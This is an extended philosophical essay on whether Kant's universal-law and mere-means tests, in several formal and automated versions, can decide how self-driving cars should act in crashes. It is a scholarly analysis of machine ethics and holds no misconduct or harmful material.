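Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Either *a* can rationally believe that both actions could take place, or *a* cannot rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could hold together. The second possibility allows some coercion. For example, suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no car is coming, and someone sees a car she has missed and pulls her back. The two actions are incompatible, but the reasons for them could not hold together: her plan applied only if the road was clear, and her rescuer acted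 because it was not. The rescuer therefore respects her autonomy. Stopping an unethical plan, as in self-defence, does not violate autonomy either.

Their third principle concerns utility. A plan passes if

◇ₐ ∀*B* ( *E*(*B*) → *u*(*A*) ≥ *u*(*B*) )

Here *A* is the planned action, *B* is any alternative to it in the same circumstances, and *u* gives an action's total expected utility for everyone it affects. The agent must be able to believe rationally that no eligible alternative would produce more expected utility than *A*. *E* restricts the comparison to alternatives that are available, generalisable and respectful of autonomy. The harm-minimising rule ranks every manoeuvre the car can perform, whereas this principle excludes any that fail the generalisation or autonomy test, however good their consequences.

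Expected utility settles some ordinary driving questions, such as whether a car should wait for a gap before pulling out of a side street. In some places, drivers expect others to pull out without waiting, and they make room. Where drivers do not expect this, it could cause a crash, so waiting has the higher expected utility and the car should wait.

Kim and colleagues settle their more dangerous case by considering autonomy alone. A pedestrian dashes in front of a moving car, and another car is following closely. If the first car brakes hard, it will miss the pedestrian but may be hit from behind. Kim and colleagues compare the plans of braking at once and not braking with the other people's plans that death or injury would prevent.

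Braking passes the universal-law test because the agent can rationally believe that the following driver might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because the agent cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian could carry on with her plans. Since braking is the only plan that passes, the car should brake, and the utility principle is not needed to rank plans.

The answer is plausible, but it depends on a sharp line between the improbable and the impossible. If the pedestrian had a one-in-twenty chance of leaping clear, the agent could rationally believe that not braking was compatible with the pedestrian's plans. Both options would then pass the autonomy test, and the agent would choose between them by utility. If the software rounded that chance down to zero, not braking would fail the test. Kim and colleagues set no threshold for rounding, and when harm is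 unavoidable, the threshold could determine whether any manoeuvre passes.

### Deriving a prohibition

Kim and colleagues use logical notation but do not define a system of deduction, so a person has to argue each case through. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, April 2026) presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, a system that has its own rules of inference and uses the practical reading of "contradiction".

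A maxim has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), meaning "I will do φ₁ in order to achieve φ₂". Olson's version of the false promise concerns Karli, who wants money to travel and considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan:

*M* = For( Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli) )

To turn this into a universal law, the logic replaces names with variables. The agent and anyone or anything named in the purpose become "every". Anyone or anything named only in the action becomes "some". Karli appears in the purpose and Jan only in the action, so the universal law of the maxim, UL(*M*), is

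∀*a*₁ ( Wills(*a*₁, HasTravelMoney(*a*₁)) → ∃*a*₂ Does(*a*₁, falsePromise(*a*₂)) )

Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The law does not require everyone to deceive Jan.

The permissibility rule then combines the law with the original maxim. Let Γ be a set of facts about the world. Acting on *M* is permissible for agent *a* if and only if

Γ, Wills(*a*, UL(*M*)) ∧ Wills(*a*, *M*) ⊬ ⊥

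The symbol ⊬ means "does not entail" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The maxim is impermissible if the facts, willing the law and willing the maxim together entail a contradiction.

For Karli's case, Olson assumes three facts. Somebody else also wants travel money. A promise to repay gets someone money only if the lender believes it. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. The derivation then runs as follows:

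1. Karli wills the universal law. Since someone else wants travel money, that person also makes a false promise.
2. Lenders therefore do not believe promises to repay, and such promises do not get anyone money.
3. In this logic, whoever wills something also wills what follows from it. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise not be a means of getting money.
4. Karli also wills her maxim. A rational agent who acts for a purpose takes the action to be a cause of it, so she wills that her false promise be a means of getting money.
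5. Nobody can consistently will both. The maxim is impermissible.

The conclusion that lying is wrong comes from facts about lending and rules about what it is to will something, and is not itself one of the three facts.

The logic can also distinguish the two kinds of contradiction. In the earlier example, the conflict concerns whether Karli's action will achieve the purpose in her maxim. In another example, she refuses ever to help anyone so that she has more leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can stay alive without some help. Willing the universal law then commits Karli to a world in which she is dead, but she must be alive to will anything. This contradiction in the will yields a duty to help someone at some time.

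The assumption about lenders is much too strong, because lenders still believe most borrowers even though some people make false promises. If one adds to Γ the fact that a single person has made a false promise to repay, it follows that no lender believes any promise and that Karli acts wrongly even when she borrows honestly. Olson recognises that the problem arises because the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express that promising survives occasional abuse. A future version would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

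### Handing the test to a theorem prover

Olson writes out the proofs for a human reader. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had earlier used Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. Singh started from an existing logic of obligation and added the universal-law test as an axiom, in about 100 lines of code.

In Singh's version, a maxim has three parts: circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*. To will a maxim is to perform the act whenever the circumstances hold. A maxim is effective for an agent if the goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim. The axiom prohibits any maxim that stops being effective once everyone wills it. Olson also relies on the practical reading but derives ineffectiveness from rules about causes. He leaves circumstances out of the maxim because people could tailor them to get the answer they want. Singh keeps them and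 concedes that someone must decide which circumstances are morally relevant.

In Isabelle, the axiom produced inconsistencies when applied to maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", a problem that, according to Singh, the philosophical literature had not discussed. Singh therefore restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. A separate program then found a model that satisfies all the axioms, which shows that the restricted version is consistent.

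Singh's main demonstration concerns lies and jokes. Both involve saying something false, but a liar needs someone to believe it and a joker does not. Given the assumption that nobody would believe a statement if everyone said it falsely, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible.

A third proof concerns a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. In later work, Korsgaard argued that one may lie to him if he conceals his intentions. Singh encoded Korsgaard's assumptions about what the murderer believes, but Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible without using them. The assumptions were too weak to generate a prohibition, as noted in a code comment. The proof therefore reaches Korsgaard's conclusion but does not reproduce her argument for it.

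Singh also compared the system with the original logic and with a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. The new system passed all eight tests, Kroy's passed two and the original logic passed none. The tests included whether obligations could contradict each other and whether the system could prohibit violence. Singh chose the tests and used them while developing the system, so passing them all shows that it behaves as intended, not that it captures Kant. The paper mentions a self-driving car that must hit three pedestrians or swerve into a tree and kill its passenger, but only to explain why machines need ethics, and Singh did not enter the case into Isabelle.

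### What the test offers a designer

*The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative* (Bagnoli, 2021) reports an "overwhelming consensus" that the universal-law formula fails as a procedure for determining which actions are right. The formula may still be useful as a constraint that removes some options before another rule chooses among the rest, as in Kim and colleagues' scheme.

The main attraction of the universal-law test is that it prevents people from making exceptions for themselves. Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to drive past a queue and cut in at the last moment, so that its customers get home ahead of other drivers. This works only while other cars wait their turn. If every manufacturer did the same, nobody would get ahead and the purpose would fail. The test excludes the practice however small the harm, whereas a harm-minimising rule might allow it if it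 caused no crashes and only small delays.

The reasoning can also be inspected. Isabelle can list the facts it used in a proof, so a regulator who disagreed with a prohibition could challenge a particular premise. Singh contrasts this with Delphi, a program that learned to make moral judgements from a large set of human ones. An early version approved of genocide if it made everyone happy, and nobody could trace that judgement to a principle.

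Under Olson's rule, permissions are harder to check than prohibitions. A prohibition comes with a derivation that anyone can follow, but a permission requires that no contradiction follow from the facts. No general method can confirm this for a logic as expressive as Olson's. A system that searched for a contradiction and found none might have stopped too early or lacked a relevant fact.

Finally, the universal-law test does not require designers to list forbidden acts. Goodall found that a car following Asimov's laws would need an endless series of exceptions. Olson similarly argues that a rule against harm forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient unless someone has written an exception. The universal-law test applies to an act together with its purpose. Cutting to save the patient's life still achieves its purpose if every surgeon does it, so the maxim passes.

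But designers still need moral judgement to describe the action. In another of Olson's examples, Karli murders Jan to get a job. If the maxim described the murder, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells, it might pass the test. Both Olson and Singh supply the maxims by hand, and neither system can derive one from a traffic scene.

### Whose maxim, and must a machine be a moral agent?

A car's software has no obvious maxim of its own, so Kim and colleagues take the agent *a* to be the software's designer when no human is driving. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, also trace a robot's actions to the will of its programmers, but they want the algorithm itself to assess each possible action as it runs. It would simulate whether one would want the action to become a general law, and would act only if the result agreed with a consensus reached in public debate.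 Asking what people would want, rather than looking for a contradiction, brings back the consequences that Mill had in mind.

Whether a maxim passes the test can depend on whether it is attributed to the manufacturer or the car. The manufacturer whose cars cut into queues wants its customers to get ahead of everyone else, and that purpose fails if all manufacturers copy it. If the car is instead given the maxim "I will join the queue late in order to reach the exit", the maxim may pass, because cars could still reach the exit if they all joined late. A designer's maxim is the more natural one to test, since the designer has reasons and chooses a policy for a whole fleet. It may also include commercial purposes that nobody could infer from the car's behaviour.

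Some philosophers think that Kantian standards cannot apply to machines. According to Sanwoolu (2025), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves hold that these standards, unlike consequentialist ones, presuppose a moral agent, which an AI system is not. Manna and Nath (2021) give a related argument about duty in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. His conduct conforms with duty but does not come from duty, so it has no moral worth. A machine cannot choose to depart from its program, and at best it resembles the shopkeeper.

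Manna and Nath are replying partly to Thomas Powers, who wrote in 2006 about the prospects for a Kantian machine. Powers considered it an advantage that a machine would not suffer from weakness of will, because it would always do what it had worked out it ought to do. Manna and Nath think this inability to do otherwise disqualifies it. Kant himself thought that "ought" did not apply to a perfectly good will, because such a will necessarily follows the moral law.

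Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but denies that this makes the universal-law test useless. A child who tells the truth because a parent insists on it acts rightly without being a full moral agent. Similarly, designers can make a machine "morally constrained" without holding it morally accountable. This seems right for cars, since people at risk on the road need the car to stay within certain limits and are no worse off if its restraint has no moral worth. If the maxim being tested is the designer's, there is also a human agent to whom Kant's standards plainly apply.

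The objection has more force if the machine composes its own maxims, as Sanwoolu proposes. Kantians use practical judgement to decide which features of a situation belong in a maxim. Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can play a similar role because they weigh each word in light of its context. In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to apply Kant's test to a man who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first formulated a maxim about wasting energy and concluded that it failed. Asked for alternatives, it suggested one in which the man could not afford a better oven, which might pass or fail, and one in which he would use the oven just once while working towards something more sustainable, which would probably pass. Gemini's verdict changed with the maxim, although the man had done the same thing each time. Its reasons were mostly about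 depleted resources and stalled innovation.

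## Why the universal-law test decides too little: triviality and missing priority rules

To apply the universal-law test to the three-way case, a carmaker would first have to state a maxim, and at least three are plausible. It could steer the car towards the fewest people to reduce deaths, keep the car in its lane to avoid redirecting harm onto people who were safe, or protect the passenger so that the passenger survives. Utilitarians would choose to reduce deaths, and many buyers would presumably like a car that protected them. Lawlor (2021) defends lane-keeping in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, arguing that an automated car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. Lawlor thinks this holds even if one should divert the trolley in the standard trolley case.

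### Three maxims that all pass

On the practical reading, the test asks whether a maxim would still achieve its purpose if every carmaker adopted it.

| Maxim | If every carmaker adopts it | Manoeuvres it allows in the CERTAIN version |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards the fewest people, to reduce deaths | Crashes still kill fewer people | Left or right |
| Keep the lane, so as not to redirect harm | The car still spares people outside its lane | Straight |
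| Protect the passenger, so that the passenger survives | The passenger still survives the crash | Straight or left |

All three maxims seem to pass the test, and between them they allow every manoeuvre, so the car may kill four pedestrians, one pedestrian or its own passenger. Philosophers call this failure triviality, because the test permits nearly every candidate action and so gives a designer no basis for choosing among them.

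The universal-law test detects maxims that would defeat themselves if everyone adopted them. If everyone made false promises, nobody would trust a promise, and if every driver cut in, there would be no orderly queue to cut into. A swerve depends on the tyres, the road and the position of the people nearby, none of which changes when other cars are programmed the same way, so the test detects no such problem in a rule for swerving.

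The universal-law test cannot by itself settle whether the passenger-protecting maxim is contradictory if the carmaker's purpose is to keep its customers safe wherever they are. If every carmaker adopted the maxim, customers would be protected in cars but endangered by other companies' cars when they walked. There would be a contradiction only if this defeated the carmaker's purpose, which would happen if the added danger outweighed the protection. To find out, one would have to add up the risks, as a rule utilitarian does.

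The maxims may instead fail Kant's other test, by producing contradictions in the will. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objects that Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's generalisation principle tests only for contradictions in conception. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, explains how modern Kantians use contradictions in the will to argue against violence. They argue that nobody can coherently will a world in which people kill whenever it suits their projects, because being killed would stop them from pursuing their own.

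The argument against violence does not separate the three crash maxims, because a car that follows any of them will sometimes kill someone. If the mere possibility of being killed produced a contradiction, all three would fail. According to Millgram, the argument requires that a world where everyone acted on the maxim would seriously impede the projects a person might adopt. Unavoidable-harm cases are probably too rare for any of the three policies to do that, even lane-keeping, which kills four people in cases where the car could have killed one. Ranking the policies by how dangerous they are would again be utilitarian reasoning.

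### From Hegel to Powers

McDonald connects this weakness with Hegel's charge that Kant's principle is an "empty formalism". Korsgaard's reply to Hegel works for false promises because they depend on a practice that universal deceit would destroy. The reply doesn't extend to hitting a pedestrian, which depends on no such practice.

Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, applied the objection to computing. A machine could check a maxim for consistency and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Programmers might strengthen the check with subsidiary maxims and what Powers called "buttressing" rules. Powers warned that the check might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, which would make it vacuous.

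Kant himself seems to have needed extra rules. McDonald reports Powers's point that Kant's argument against suicide relies on a further claim about the purpose of self-love, which the universal-law formula does not supply. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson do not provide such rules. In an earlier version of their work, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker 2019), they say that their three principles are each necessary for ethical conduct but may not be jointly sufficient.

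A Kantian could accept the result. As Millgram notes, the test concerns what a person *can* will, so plans with awful consequences may pass. On this view, a carmaker may choose freely among the three maxims, just as people may choose which of their talents to develop. This position is coherent, but it gives the carmaker little to tell the families of four people who died when the car could have killed one, because the absence of a contradiction doesn't explain why the car went straight.

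### How the wording changes the verdict

The verdict also depends on how someone words the maxim. Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to protect passengers at all costs. The maxim passes if the purpose is to keep passengers alive, but it fails if the purpose is to outsell rivals whose cars are less protective, because that advantage would disappear once every rival did the same. The software and the danger to pedestrians are the same in both cases. Kantians can reasonably say that purposes matter morally, but a regulator can't determine the manufacturer's purpose by inspecting the code.

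A bad plan can also pass the test if someone makes it narrow enough. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes an ambulance driver who uses the siren because heavy traffic is about to make him late for an appointment with his boss. This narrow rule passes because the circumstances are so rare that he could still get away with using the siren if every ambulance driver in the same position did likewise.

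*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) describes a designer who programs a self-driving ambulance with a separate instruction for each pair of locations and each hour of the day. Each instruction tells the ambulance to use its siren on a non-emergency trip if this would save time, and applies so seldom that other drivers would not start to ignore sirens because of it. Together, the instructions turn the siren on for every routine trip, a plan that fails the universal-law test.

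Hooker and Kim respond that a plan must state the agent's most general reasons, as in the case of the stolen watch, and they call such a plan "maximal". Let *C* be the agent's reasons and *D* a narrower set, so that *D* implies *C* but not the reverse. If the agent's plan is "*C*, therefore do *A*", then "*D*, therefore do *A*" does not count as a plan. The driver would presumably also use the siren if he were late to collect his children from day care. His real reason is that he needs to be on time, and a plan based on that reason fails the test because the city would crack down if every driver acted on it.

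This works well against evasion, but someone has to find the real reason. Hooker and Kim leave this to humans and maintain that their method requires human judgement only about matters of fact. That may be right for a lone driver. But a crash policy comes out of discussions among engineers, lawyers and sales staff, who may support it for different reasons, and there may be no fact about which reason is the company's. Hooker and Kim say that if a neural network chooses the action, the designer must investigate what would happen if every ambulance followed the network. That is hard to assess when nobody can see how the network reaches its decisions.

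Olson, who worried that murder might be described as destroying cells, is more cautious. He admits that choosing the right description probably still requires moral intuition and judgement. He also leaves circumstances out of maxims, which creates a difficulty for crashes. Under his rules for replacing names with variables, the maxim "I will hit a pedestrian in order that my passenger survives" becomes the universal law that everyone who wants a passenger to survive hits some pedestrian. This law covers every ordinary journey and leaves out the emergency that was the reason for the maxim.

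The universal-law test would remain trivial even with a perfect rule for wording maxims. The three crash maxims are already general, and none has a hidden broader purpose that would fail the test. Banning narrow descriptions stops people from disguising bad plans, but it gives no way to choose among workable plans that are stated honestly.

### When every manoeuvre violates autonomy

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's autonomy principle has the opposite problem, because death conflicts with most people's plans. They say their braking example is "not a trolley car dilemma", because braking does not necessarily cause an accident. They do not work through a case in which every option kills someone, but their definitions imply an answer.

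A manoeuvre violates a person's autonomy if it is clearly incompatible with what that person plans to do, even though the reasons for both could hold together. Suppose that everyone in the CERTAIN version plans to go home after finishing the day's errands. Then:

1. If the car goes straight, the four pedestrians ahead die. The designer cannot rationally believe that they could also go home.
2. The reasons for the two plans can hold together, since a car may be unable to stop on a day when a pedestrian has finished her errands. Going straight therefore violates autonomy.
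3. By the same reasoning, going left violates the autonomy of the lone pedestrian, and going right violates that of the passenger.
4. The utility principle compares a manoeuvre only with alternatives that have passed the other two tests. None has passed, so there is nothing to compare.

Every manoeuvre satisfies the utility principle, because there is no eligible alternative that could do better. Even going straight satisfies it, although that kills four people instead of one. The autonomy principle still forbids all three manoeuvres, so the car has no instruction.

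The deadlock remains even if the car keeps its lane, because Kim and colleagues treated failing to brake as a violation of autonomy, so a car can violate autonomy without changing course. It also remains if the four pedestrians are crossing illegally. Hooker and Kim allow interference that prevents only unethical behaviour. In their example, a robot that locks its owner in a closet to stop the owner from falsifying a tax form violates autonomy, because it also prevents any number of innocent actions. A car that kills a jaywalker violates autonomy for the same reason.

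Consent offers a more promising solution. Kim and colleagues hold that a person who consents to a risk of interference in effect adds a condition to their plans. A passenger who knowingly accepted a car that might sacrifice its occupant would be planning to go home unless such a crash occurred. Going right would then be the only manoeuvre that respected autonomy, so the car would hit the truck.

But one could say something similar about everyone on the road. Suppose each person's plan is to go home unless a nearby car is unable to stop. The designer's reasons include the fact that the car cannot stop, so they cannot hold at the same time as the reasons for anyone's plan. Because of this clause in the victims' plans, the autonomy principle goes from forbidding all three manoeuvres to forbidding none, and the utility principle selects left or right. The logic does not answer the moral question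 of whether people give informed consent to such risks by stepping into a street.

Adding probabilities changes the result just as abruptly. In the RISK version, everyone has some chance of survival, so the designer can rationally believe that everyone's plans could go ahead. All three manoeuvres pass the test, and the car goes left because this minimises expected deaths. If the software treated low chances as zero, the result would depend on the cut-off.

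| Survival chances treated as zero | Manoeuvres that pass | The car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | All three | Left |
| Below 0.25 | Straight and left | Left |
| Below 0.35 | Straight | Straight |
| Below 0.50 | None | No instruction |

With a cut-off of 0.35, a principle meant to protect people sends the car towards four pedestrians, which raises expected deaths from 0.79 to 2.42. Kim and colleagues mention a fuller principle of joint autonomy, which considers several people's plans together. They designed it for cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd, which is bound to interfere with someone's plans but not with any particular person's. If the four pedestrians' chances are independent, the probability that all of them survive is only about 3 per cent, so the fuller principle would also rule out going straight at this cut-off, which avoids the perverse result but brings back the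 deadlock.

### What to do when duties conflict

A constraint selects a manoeuvre only if it rules out all but one. McDonald reports Powers's point that the universal-law formula, understood as a constraint, identifies what is forbidden but not what one ought to do. When several options remain, or none, the car needs a priority rule to determine which duty prevails when two cannot both be met.

Kant thought that real duties never conflict. In a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Wright quotes in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Kant argues that two opposed rules cannot both be necessary, so a collision of duties is "not even conceivable". He adds that a person can have two conflicting *grounds* of obligation, one of which is too weak to impose a duty. The stronger ground then prevails, but the passage gives no scale for measuring strength. In the three-way case,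 each person's life is a ground for not steering into that person, and the universal-law test does not determine which ground is strongest.

Wright points out that actual laws conflict. One traffic law might require drivers to stop at stop signs, and another might forbid them to stop in front of military bases. The two laws conflict if a local agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's denial as a demand that authorities make the law consistent, by qualifying one of the rules or stating which takes priority.

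A program cannot simply store the conflicting duties. Standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation, assumes that duties never conflict. Suppose a programmer drops that assumption and keeps the other rules. If the car ought not to go straight, ought not to go left and ought not to go right, then it ought to do none of these things. But it has no other option, so it cannot meet the combined duty. In classical logic anything follows from an impossibility, so the program could prove both that the car ought to sound its horn and that it ought to stay silent.

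Olson's logic could also produce conflicting obligations in another way. It treats any maxim that it cannot prove permissible as impermissible, and it defines an action as obligatory if omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. If a program could not prove that the car may swerve in order to save lives, or that it may refrain from swerving for the same purpose, both maxims would count as impermissible, and the car would be obliged both to swerve and not to swerve.

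### Rules with exceptions

Conflicts are easier to handle if rules can have exceptions, but exceptions require a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this. In Wright's example, we conclude that a bird called Chilly flies because birds fly, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Chilly is a penguin. A car might similarly follow a rule to stay off the pavement, suspend it when a child runs into the road and the pavement is empty, and restore it on detecting someone on the pavement.

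Powers argued that Kantian rules are of this kind. Suicide out of self-love may be wrong, but even Kant might permit someone to die to save people they love, and the exception does not refute the general rule. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2011) distinguishes three ways of understanding the universal-law test. A machine could deduce actions directly from facts, which Powers calls mere consistency. It could use non-monotonic logic to imitate commonsense practical reasoning, or it could aim for coherency, adjusting its commitments much as people revise their beliefs. The last two can accommodate exceptions, but each still needs a way to decide which commitment should yield.

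A non-monotonic version of the three-way case shows the gap. Give the car six default rules, each forbidding it to kill one of the six people, and the fact that it must go straight, left or right. The logic looks for sets of rules that are consistent with this fact and to which no further rule can be added without contradiction. Three sets qualify:

- If the car goes straight, it keeps the rules protecting the lone pedestrian and the passenger.
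- If it goes left, it keeps every rule except the one protecting the lone pedestrian.
- If it goes right, it keeps every rule except the one protecting the passenger.

Wright's "skeptical" reasoning accepts only what follows from all the sets, which is that the car will go straight, left or right. "Credulous" reasoning commits the car to one set but does not determine which. The logic does not favour a set of five rules over a set of two, since nothing more can be added to either. Preferring the larger set because it protects more people would be aggregation. Wright favours credulous reasoning for the law because someone with authority then has to make and justify the choice. For a car, that person would have to do so before the crash.

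Millgram argues that people who follow the test must act on policies without exceptions, yet everyone's projects depend on others occasionally making exceptions for them. A parking guard in Milan, for example, refused to let Millgram stop briefly to unload luggage, and the day's plans had to change. Millgram concludes that if everyone followed the test, such refusals would be universal, so the policy of following it would produce a contradiction in the will and fail the test itself. A Kantian could reply that a sensible parking policy already allows brief unloading. Carmakers can write similar exceptions into their rules, but they must then decide which exceptions are justified, and they wanted the test to decide that.

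### McDonald's "Veer" case

McDonald describes a future in which everyone, unlike the people in the deadlock, has consented to die. They all ride in automated vehicles and agree to a policy of self-protection, under which a vehicle may save its occupants when a crash seems inevitable by veering towards a pedestrian, or a group of pedestrians smaller than the number of people inside.

McDonald argues that this policy passes all three of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's principles. Everyone could adopt it without defeating its purpose, and it respects autonomy because everyone has agreed to it. It maximises utility, at least where the occupants outnumber the people the vehicle hits. McDonald nevertheless thinks the policy is wrong because it sacrifices innocent bystanders merely as a means of saving others. McDonald does not think killing them is excusable just because they accepted the same terms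 when they bought their own vehicles.

The case shows that adding autonomy and utility to the universal-law test does not guarantee Kantian results. It is less clear whether the policy is wrong. On Thomson's account, the occupants do not use the pedestrian as a means, because they would be just as safe if the pedestrian vanished. The policy would also make everyone safer if vehicles applied it only when it saved more people and everyone spent similar amounts of time driving and walking. McDonald needs a broader account of using someone as a mere means, or a different reason why people cannot waive their protection as pedestrians.

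### Ranking duties or letting utility decide

If restricting how people word their maxims is not enough, a Kantian could add a ranking. Hanna, in *The Philosophy of the Future, #55*, puts Kant's formulas in a fixed order, with the universal-law formula before those about humanity, autonomy and a community of equals because it is a precondition for them. This ordering determines which test to apply first, but it does not rank people who have the same claim under the same formula. In the CERTAIN version, the lone pedestrian and the passenger can both appeal to their humanity.

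A more useful ranking would compare particular duties or rights, as Wright's does. It might require a car to protect bystanders before passengers, or the reverse. But either rule would still work if every carmaker adopted it, so the universal-law test permits both. The triviality problem therefore applies to rankings too, and the choice of ranking needs some other justification.

When several plans pass, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson's scheme already chooses among them by utility. One could extend it to deadlocks, where no plan passes, by ranking all the manoeuvres by utility. The car could then always choose, except in exact ties, and in the three-way case it would choose the manoeuvre that minimises harm.

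The Kantian tests could still affect some crash policies. If every carmaker programmed its cars to hit helmeted motorcyclists to reduce injuries, and riders responded by no longer wearing helmets, the policy would defeat its own purpose and so fail the universal-law test. But riders have little reason to respond that way. The tests have more influence on ordinary driving, where they rule out jumping queues and misusing sirens. In a crash where every option passes or every option fails, the algorithm selects an option by its utility.

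Whether the result is still Kantian depends on where the utility principle comes from. Kim and colleagues derive it from the idea that reasons do not depend on who one is. If I must regard happiness as valuable in itself, I must regard anyone's happiness as valuable, and a utilitarian infers that I should maximise the total. The principle is therefore more than an arbitrary tie-breaker. But they concede in a footnote that one might instead maximise the utility of the worst-off person, or combine utility with fairness. They use the total because it seems close enough for many practical purposes.

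The Kantian premise that everyone's good matters equally is compatible with two different answers to the three-way case. If only survival counts, maximising the total in the RISK version means going left, while concern for the worst-off person favours going straight, because each pedestrian ahead has a 0.40 chance of surviving and the lone pedestrian would have only 0.30. McDonald would look for the missing content in Kant's principle against treating people merely as means and his requirement to treat them as ends, which also gives us a positive duty to further their aims.

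## Kantian procedures that add content: persons as ends, rights and lotteries

The mere-means principle concerns what an action does to particular people, so it might distinguish between crash manoeuvres that the universal-law test treats alike. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turned the principle into a test that a computer can run.

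Someone first has to describe the situation as a causal model. The model lists the available actions, the goals of each, their consequences, equations that state what causes what, and whether each action or consequence is good or bad for each person. An event *v* is a cause of *g*, written *v* ⇝ *g*, if both occur and *g* would not have occurred without *v*. An action *a* treats person *p* as a means if

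∃*v* ( *a* ⇝ *v* ∧ *v* affects *p* ∧ ∃*g* ( *v* ⇝ *g* ∧ *g* is a goal of *a* ) )

An action treats a person as a means if it achieves one of its goals only by bringing about something that affects that person. It treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for that person and none is bad for them. The test permits an action if it also treats as an end everyone it treats as a means.

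In the classic trolley case, the goal of diverting the trolley is to save the five. They would still survive if the man on the side track lived through the collision, so his death does not cause their survival and the test permits diverting. In the three-way case, going left likewise saves the four people ahead whether or not the lone pedestrian leaps clear, and going right saves them whether or not the passenger survives hitting the truck. Going straight kills the four, but their deaths do not help the lone pedestrian or the passenger. The test therefore permits all three manoeuvres.

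The test forbids hitting someone in order to stop the car. Suppose the brakes have failed and the car can stop short of the four pedestrians only by ramming a small car, which would kill its driver. The collision harms the driver, the four would die without it, and no goal of the manoeuvre is good for the driver. The test therefore forbids ramming the small car, even though doing so would kill one person instead of four. Such cases are probably rare. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, so the prohibition matters mainly when the car would hit an occupied vehicle.

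Even then, the answer depends on how the model represents the harm. If it lists the collision as bad for the driver, the test forbids ramming the car. If it lists the driver's injury as a separate event and counts only the injury as bad, the test permits ramming, because the car would have stopped even if the driver had been unhurt.

The test's result depends just as much on the stated goals. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will please Celia. The test forbids this, although everyone ends up happier, and permits it once Bob also aims at Alice's happiness. This requirement is plausible for Bob, but it creates a loophole for cars. If the self-driving car also had the goal of calling an ambulance for the driver it rammed, one of its goals would be good for the driver, and the test would permit the collision.

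Lindner and Bentzen also define a broader sense of "means", in which an action uses anyone affected by its direct consequences, whether or not affecting them helps achieve the goal. Going left then uses the lone pedestrian and going right uses the passenger, so the test forbids both. Whether it also forbids going straight depends on how the programmer writes the equations. If they make going straight a cause of the four deaths, the test forbids it and the car has no permitted manoeuvre. But the programmer could instead attribute the deaths to the car not swerving, just as Lindner and Bentzen attribute a drowning woman's death to the absence of a rescue in their model of a man who refuses to save her. Going straight would then not be a cause of the deaths, and it would be the only permitted manoeuvre.

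The narrower sense permits every option, so the car needs another rule to choose between them. Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which is to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They base it on Kant's remark that everyone should try to further the ends of others as far as he can, though that remark does not mention numbers. If the goal of each manoeuvre is to save everyone it can, going straight benefits two people and going left or right benefits five. The car may then go left or right, which the harm-minimising rule also recommends. If the manufacturer's only goal were the passenger's survival, going straight and going left would benefit one person each, and the car might drive into the four pedestrians.

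The model also has no probabilities, so it cannot represent the RISK version at all.

### What the agent has in mind

Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, examines the agent's reasoning to decide whether a person is being used, whereas Lindner and Bentzen trace causes. On her definition, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent uses that person to achieve an end and does not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on the person's actual consent. As on Thomson's account, a bystander who diverts a trolley does not use the man on the side track, because he plays no part in the bystander's plan. Someone who pushes a heavy man off a footbridge does use him, because she pushes him only so that his body will block the trolley.

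Thomson had argued that no such account could work. In her Loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a heavy man on the way. Diverting the trolley seems to use this man just as pushing uses the man on the footbridge, yet Thomson thought diverting was permissible. If so, the mere-means principle cannot explain why pushing is wrong.

Kleingeld replies by imagining two agents. Tili diverts the trolley to use the heavy man as a buffer, and would also push him off the footbridge. Manuela's principle is to save more lives rather than fewer, as long as she does not use anyone without their consent. She sees that five people will die on one track and one on the other, and diverts. She foresees that the man's body will stop the trolley, but this is not part of her plan. Only Tili uses him merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen's narrower test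 would forbid both agents to divert, since the five would die if the trolley did not hit the man.

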